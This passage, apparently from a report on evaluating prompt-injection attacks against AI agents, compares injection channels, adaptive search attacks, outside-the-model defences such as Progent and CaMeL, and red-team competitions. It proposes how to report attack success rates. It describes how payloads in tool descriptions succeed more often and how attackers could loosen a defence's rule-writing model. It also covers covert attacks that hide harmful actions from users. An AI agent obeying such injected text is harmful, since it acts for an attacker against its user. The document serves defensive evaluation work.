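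The low rates quoted for the prompting defences on fixed attacks also owe much to the underlying model. The lowest, 1%, was for spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injection. Without spotlighting, MetaSecAlign's rate was 5%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting lowered the rate only from 30% to 28%, and the median number of queries in successful searches rose from 13 to 14.

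The search results are themselves lower bounds. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

These failures differ from those found by Wang and by Sakib and colleagues. An attacker needs no skill to move a fixed payload to another channel, only access to that channel, whereas rewriting a payload for the same channel takes repeated queries and a way to improve on failed attempts. Fixing one weakness may leave the other untouched. For instance, retraining a model on payloads refined for tool outputs might do nothing to stop payloads in tool descriptions.

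### Rules enforced outside the model

Nasr and colleagues left out two of the best-known defences, CaMeL and the tool filter. Both fix which tools the agent may use before it reads any tool output, so a payload in that output is bound to fail in most of the selected scenarios. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers report no successful injections within their threat model. An agent defended by CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

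That reason for leaving them out depends on the channel. Whatever chooses the tools normally has to read their descriptions, so it could read a payload in a description before the plan is fixed. The tool filter's 0% attack success rate against poisoned descriptions is encouraging, but it comes from one payload that nobody had adapted to the filter.

Progent, another defence of this kind, uses software to check every tool call against rules about what the user's task allows and to block calls that break them. Its developers reported that it cut the ASR on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues independently repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Averaged over three runs, Progent cut the ASR from 25.8% to 4.2%, and their hand-written adaptive attack reached 2.6%.

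This is evidence against the view that every defence fails once the attacker adapts, but it is limited, as Narisetty and colleagues stress. They tested one weak model with one attack template and left stronger optimised attacks for later work. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the fixed ones, so an attacker who knew both would use the fixed ones and succeed at least 4.2% of the time. This attempt to adapt therefore failed, but a better one might succeed.

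Their threat model treats web pages, documents, files, emails, tool results, memory and other agents' messages as untrusted, but the experiment covers only AgentDojo's injections, which arrive in tool results. A check on tool calls may well work against attacks through other channels too, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker persuaded the model. The weak point is the way the rules are made. *AutoDojo* (2026) explains that Progent uses a second language model to derive the rules from the user's task and update them as the agent works. DRIFT, a similar defence, uses one to plan the agent's steps and check each action against the plan. If an attacker's text reaches that second model through any channel, it might loosen the rules, and the software would then enforce the looser version.

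*AutoDojo* runs optimised attacks against both defences, but its reported rates may understate what an attacker could achieve. The search uses GPT-OSS-120B as the second model to save money, while the reported rates come from tests with GPT-4o. The search therefore fits its payloads to a different system from the one tested, and an attacker who searched against GPT-4o directly might do better.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) avoids having to choose a channel. Its strongest simulated attacker has complete control of the model, which always obeys and tries every attack in a library, including repeated requests for the user's approval. If the checks outside the model still block every unauthorised action, the result holds whether a web page, an email or a tool description persuaded the model. The result covers only the attacks in the library. The threat model also trusts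 the tools' own code, so it excludes a supplier whose tool does something other than what the approved call describes.

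## How to report the gap

A buyer can't tell from an attack success rate (ASR) alone who the attacker was, which channels they could write to or how many tries they had. Testers usually know all this and can set it out in a short table. The example below gives invented results for Alder, a fictional office assistant whose users can install tools from a public directory.

### A report for an invented agent

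Alder's tester writes 200 different user tasks, 50 of each of four kinds, and pairs each with a different attacker's goal that a script can check. The attacker supplies one of the agent's tools. The tester runs every pair twice, once with a fixed payload in that tool's output and once with the same payload in the tool's description.

| Kind of task | Successes through output | Successes through description |
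|---|---|---|
| Email (50) | 4 | 15 |
| Calendar (50) | 3 | 12 |
| Expenses (50) | 9 | 2 |
| Web research (50) | 6 | 4 |
| All 200 | 22 | 33 |

The report on Alder then has these lines, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Line | What the tester reports | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| System | Alder 2.1, production safeguards on | The results may not hold for other versions or settings. |
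| Attacker access | Supplies one tool; can't write to the user's messages or the system prompt | The results are for tool suppliers, not for people who can only email the user. |
| Channels tested | The tool's output and description | The rates describe these two channels only. |
| Reachable but untested | The tool's name and parameters, and files it saves | Attacks through these could succeed more often. |
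| No payload | 0 of 200 | Alder rarely or never does what the attacker wants unprompted. |
| Output, one attempt | 22 of 200, 11.0% (7.4% to 16.1%) | This payload succeeds at least 7% of the time in outputs. |
| Description, one attempt | 33 of 200, 16.5% (12.0% to 22.3%) | It succeeds at least 12% of the time in descriptions. |
| Best fixed channel | Description, 16.5% | The better of the two channels gives at least 12%. |
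| Per-target maximum | 19.5% (14% to 25%); the target is one kind of task; estimated by cross-fitting | An attacker who knows the kind of task, and the better channel for it, succeeds at least 14% of the time. |
| Union, two attempts | One per channel: 48 of 200, 24.0% (18.6% to 30.4%) | An attacker who tries both channels succeeds on at least 18% of tasks. |
| Repeats, 25 attempts | Fixed payload in the description: 54 of 200, 27.0% (21.3% to 33.5%) | Repetition alone succeeds on at least 21% of tasks. |
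| Adaptive, up to 25 attempts | Search may rewrite the payload and change the channel: 116 of 200, 58.0% (51.1% to 64.6%) | An attacker who searches this well succeeds on at least 51% of tasks. |
| Gap | From 11.0% (output) to 19.5% (maximum): 8.5 points (3 to 14). From 11.0% to 58.0% (adaptive): 47 points (40 to 54) | One attempt through outputs understates the adaptive attacker's success by at least 40 points. |

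Each "at least" figure holds only under the conditions in the first four lines and for tasks like those tested. The 12% figure for the best fixed channel already includes a Bonferroni correction for choosing between two channels.

Cross-fitting lowers the per-target maximum only slightly here. Adding up the higher count for each kind of task gives 42 successes, or 21%, and cross-fitting reduces the total to 39. The difference comes from web research, where descriptions led 3 to 2 in one random half of the tasks and outputs led 4 to 1 in the other, so cross-fitting counts three successes instead of six.

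The repeats line shows how much of the 47-point gap comes from extra attempts. Moving the payload to the description adds 5.5 points, repeating it up to 25 times adds another 10.5, and searching adds the last 31. Without the repeats line, a reader might credit all of the increase to the search. A tester who took these steps in another order would get a different split.

The access line limits the table to one kind of attacker, so the table's maximum doesn't include channels that this attacker can't write to. If Alder's buyer also worries about strangers who send email, the tester should write a second table for those strangers. Deciding which attackers are realistic still takes judgement, because an outsider who steals a tool maintainer's password has a supplier's access, and the tester can't measure how often that happens.

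### Percentage points beside both rates

A ratio between two rates is unstable when the lower rate is near zero and undefined when it is zero. GPT-5.4's attack success rate was 0% through outputs and 29.4% through descriptions, so the gap can be reported as 29.4 points but not as a ratio. Sakib and colleagues' suite results for Gemini 3 Flash show this instability just above zero.

| Suite | Output | Description | Gap in points | Ratio |
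|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | 21 of 105 (20.0%) | 103 of 105 (98.1%) | 78.1 | 4.9 |
| Banking | 8 of 144 (5.6%) | 112 of 144 (77.8%) | 72.2 | 14.0 |
| Travel | 3 of 42 (7.1%) | 29 of 42 (69.0%) | 61.9 | 9.7 |
| Workspace | 3 of 112 (2.7%) | 60 of 112 (53.6%) | 50.9 | 20.0 |

The ratio is highest for workspace, where the gap is smallest, and lowest for Slack, where the gap is largest. It also depends heavily on a few runs. One more successful attack through outputs in workspace would have made the ratio 15, and one fewer would have made it 30. Either change would have moved the gap by less than a point.

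The Variant Sensitivity Measure has a similar weakness because it is also a ratio. For bijection learning, it was nearly the same on Llama-3.1-8B (0.84) and Mistral-7B (0.80), even though the gap was 14 percentage points on Llama and 65 on Mistral.

A gap in percentage points isn't enough on its own. A gap between 0% and 5% means attackers can sometimes control a system that looked immune, while a gap between 60% and 65% hardly changes anyone's plans. Readers who have both rates can work out the difference and the ratio, but they can't recover the rates from either one alone.

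A tester who covers several models should also report each model's gap. In Sakib and colleagues' thirteen-model study, the gap between outputs and the higher channel averaged 9.1 points, but the median was only 1.4. A buyer who added nine points to every model's published rate would overestimate the attack success rate for most of the models and greatly underestimate it for Gemini 3 Flash.

### Other proposals for reporting

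Sakib and colleagues argue that testers who report robustness should also name the channels on which they established it. Their appendix gives both channels' rates and sample sizes for all 52 combinations of model and suite, which is close to what the middle of Alder's table shows. If a tester added a column for how often both channels succeeded on the same pair of tasks, readers could also calculate the union rate.

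A pass mark based on one channel can approve models that are more vulnerable through another. If a buyer accepted any model with an ASR of 20% or less through outputs, three of the thirteen models would pass, but two of those exceed 20% when the attacker can use whichever channel works better. Sakib and colleagues note that three models are too few to estimate how often this happens. Still, the example suggests that any pass mark should name the channels it covers.

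In their paper on jailbreak variants, Maple and colleagues ask testers to report the success rate of every variant tested, the best and mean rates, the Variant Sensitivity Measure and Union Coverage. They expect testers to object to the extra testing, and reply that anyone who reports a best rate must already have run the other variants, so publishing those results takes only a little more analysis. One of their examples is CodeAttack, which hides a request in program code. Its success rate on Claude 2 was 24% with Python and 74% with Go. CodeAttack's developers published such comparisons but put a single best figure in their abstract.

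That reply works well for variants but less well for channels. Someone who has tested only tool outputs has no unpublished results for descriptions and would have to run the attacks again. This can take fewer runs than testing every pair on both channels. Sakib and colleagues found that trying both channels on five pairs per suite, then using the more successful channel for the rest, recovered about 73% of the gap between outputs alone and the per-target maximum. For a model with 403 pairs, that would take 423 runs, compared with 403 for one channel and 806 for both. The method doesn't give the union rate or a precise rate for the weaker channel, so it is better for deciding whether to run a full test than for replacing one.

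The mean over variants is harder to justify as a measure of risk. Maple and colleagues compare two attacks. The first has a best success rate of 80% and a Variant Sensitivity Measure of 0.8, and the second has a best rate of 50% and a measure of 0.2. These figures imply mean rates of 16% and 40%, so the second attack is more consistent. But an attacker who knows the best settings for the first has no reason to use the others. Alder's table omits the mean because it is the success rate expected of an attacker who picks settings at random.

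Chouldechova and colleagues focus more on what a rate is supposed to measure. They ask for a threat model, and most lines in Alder's table give part of one. They also distinguish descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims. "The payload succeeded on 33 of 200 tasks" describes the test. "It succeeds at least 12% of the time" is an inference about other tasks of the same kind, so it needs an interval and a reason to think the 200 tasks are typical. "Alder is safe enough to read the company's mail" is an evaluation, and no line in the table is enough to show whether it is true.

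Their argument also rules out some comparisons that readers might make from a table like Alder's. If a rival has a rate of 40% after 10 attempts and Alder has 58% after 25, that doesn't show that the rival is safer. If the rival's tester tried only attacks through email, the two rates wouldn't be comparable even after the same number of attempts.

### Why MLCommons keeps the success rate

In the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues accept that ASR varies between runs and may reflect only one configuration of an attack, but they keep it because it is widely used, easy to interpret and comparable with earlier work. They report it beside a baseline, the share of unsafe responses to the same 264 requests without any jailbreak. Across eight open-weight models, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

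The baseline matters because a model may give an unsafe answer without any attack. Jailbroken requests about violent crime had an ASR of 16.67% and a baseline of 1.56%, so the attacks added about 15 points. Requests about sexual content had almost the same ASR, 17.67%, but their baseline was 20.31%, so the models answered slightly more safely under attack than without it.

For agents, the equivalent baseline is the attack success rate in runs without a payload. It is usually close to zero, as it was in Syed and Yasaei's control, because a task such as adding up a customer's spending doesn't involve changing a password. The baseline is still worth measuring when the attacker's goal resembles the user's task, as when both involve sending an email but to different addresses.

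Maple and colleagues also publish their judge's error rates, which few of the studies discussed so far do. Compared with human labels, the judge passed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. These error rates can't hold for the whole benchmark, because flagging 37.9% of all safe responses would have produced a much higher ASR than 18.65%. The human-labelled responses were probably harder to judge than the rest, so the error rates can't be used to correct the published ASRs.

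Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise. They grade models relative to a reference model, partly to cancel out errors common to all the models, but acknowledge that errors may differ between models and attacks, which would also affect the grades. Alder's script avoids most of this problem. A tester who needs a language model to judge success should add a line for the judge's two error rates.

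### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic reported the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 for both one attempt (0.2%) and 15 attempts (2.0%). thespacelab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes the benchmark, which comes from the security company Gray Swan and has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, tools and graphical interfaces. In the same comparison, the 15-attempt rate was 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

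A developer who quoted only the first number could make the model look ten times as resistant, so giving both prevents a misunderstanding. Repetition alone could explain the increase, since fifteen independent attempts with an average success rate of 0.2% would succeed at least once in at most 3.0% of cases. The rates combine coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, so they don't show whether one of these is much more vulnerable than the others.

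According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without added safeguards and in none of 129 scenarios with Auto Mode on. Auto Mode scans incoming text for hidden instructions and checks risky actions before they run. For a company that builds its own agent on Opus 5 without these safeguards, the 3.7% figure is the relevant one.

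If the tested attacks succeed in none of 129 scenarios, the 95% upper limit on their success rate is still 2.3%, assuming each scenario counts as one independent trial. Which model looks safer also depends on the test. Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark but better in the browser without added safeguards, where attacks succeeded 0.93% of the time. A buyer who wants a browser agent could reasonably give more weight to the browser result.

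Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, says that testers ran the model as a coding and computer-use agent without the extra safeguards it has in production. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card, but it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The attacker is a third party in the first case and the user in the second, and a single "agent safety" score would hide that difference. Anthropic's *Announcements* lists two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026.

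### Gray Swan's public competition

Gray Swan also ran a three-week competition in which people attacked 13 models. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan sells security testing and monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but it has published the scenarios and judging system for others to check.

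An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. The percentages are therefore covert success rates, and the ordinary ASRs would be at least as high. Comparing these percentages with AgentDojo results, which include attacks that the agent discloses, would lead a reader to underestimate how often these models followed the attacker.

The denominator also includes participants' first guesses and failed experiments, so an attacker who already has a working payload can succeed much more often than the average rate suggests. When Gray Swan reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models, those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the others 44% to 81% of the time. So Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 8.5% for an average attempt in the competition and at least 44% for attacks that had already worked on Opus 4.5, the strongest model.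 A company worried about capable attackers should plan around the higher figure.

Participants kept finding successful attacks at a roughly constant rate until the competition ended. This suggests that they would have found more in a longer competition, so the results give no upper bound. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so the 8,648 successes reflect a smaller number of separate weaknesses.

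Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped design the competition. Dziemian says that both receive the full dataset and can run the whole benchmark. They can therefore check a developer's claims with attacks the developer may not have seen. Developers receive the attacks on their own models to train defences, so a later improvement on those attacks would be weak evidence of wider resistance. Gray Swan withholds some of the data for this reason.

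### Fixed lists and common budgets

A table with a dozen lines makes it hard to compare ten models at a glance. The best solution is to choose one line as the headline and standardize its inputs. Testers could agree on a few levels of access, a numbered list of channels for each level and a common number of attempts. Alder's headline would then be "58% for a tool supplier, channel list 1, 25 attempts", and a reader could compare it with the result for any other agent tested in the same way.

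The list of channels needs a number because the true maximum can only stay the same or rise when testers add a channel. Without a number, a developer who tests four channels will tend to look worse than a competitor who tests two, which discourages thorough testing. When the list grows, testers can report results for both the old and new lists for a while, so readers can tell whether an agent has become weaker or the test has become broader.

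The MLCommons results show why this overlap is useful. The average gap between baseline and attack fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this drop as an improvement in safety, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. The three smaller models in version 1.0 had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the version 0.5 average.

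Developers can also train against a fixed list. MLCommons keeps its attacks secret to prevent this and lets authorised reviewers inspect them, but the secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the test. Publishing the channels and goals while withholding the payloads might be a workable compromise, although a developer could still strengthen the listed channels and neglect the rest.

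Allowing the same number of attempts or the same spending on each agent doesn't ensure that the attacks are equally skilled. Twenty-five attempts by an expert aren't equivalent to 25 by a weak language model. Testers can reduce this problem by running the same search program on every agent, but the program may work better against some agents than others, so they should report its name and version beside the number of attempts.

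Agents can't always be put in a single ranking when results are reported by access level. One agent may resist attacks from tool suppliers better than another but resist attacks in strangers' emails worse. An overall score would have to weight the two kinds of attacker, and the right weights depend on whether the buyer installs outside tools and who can email the agent.
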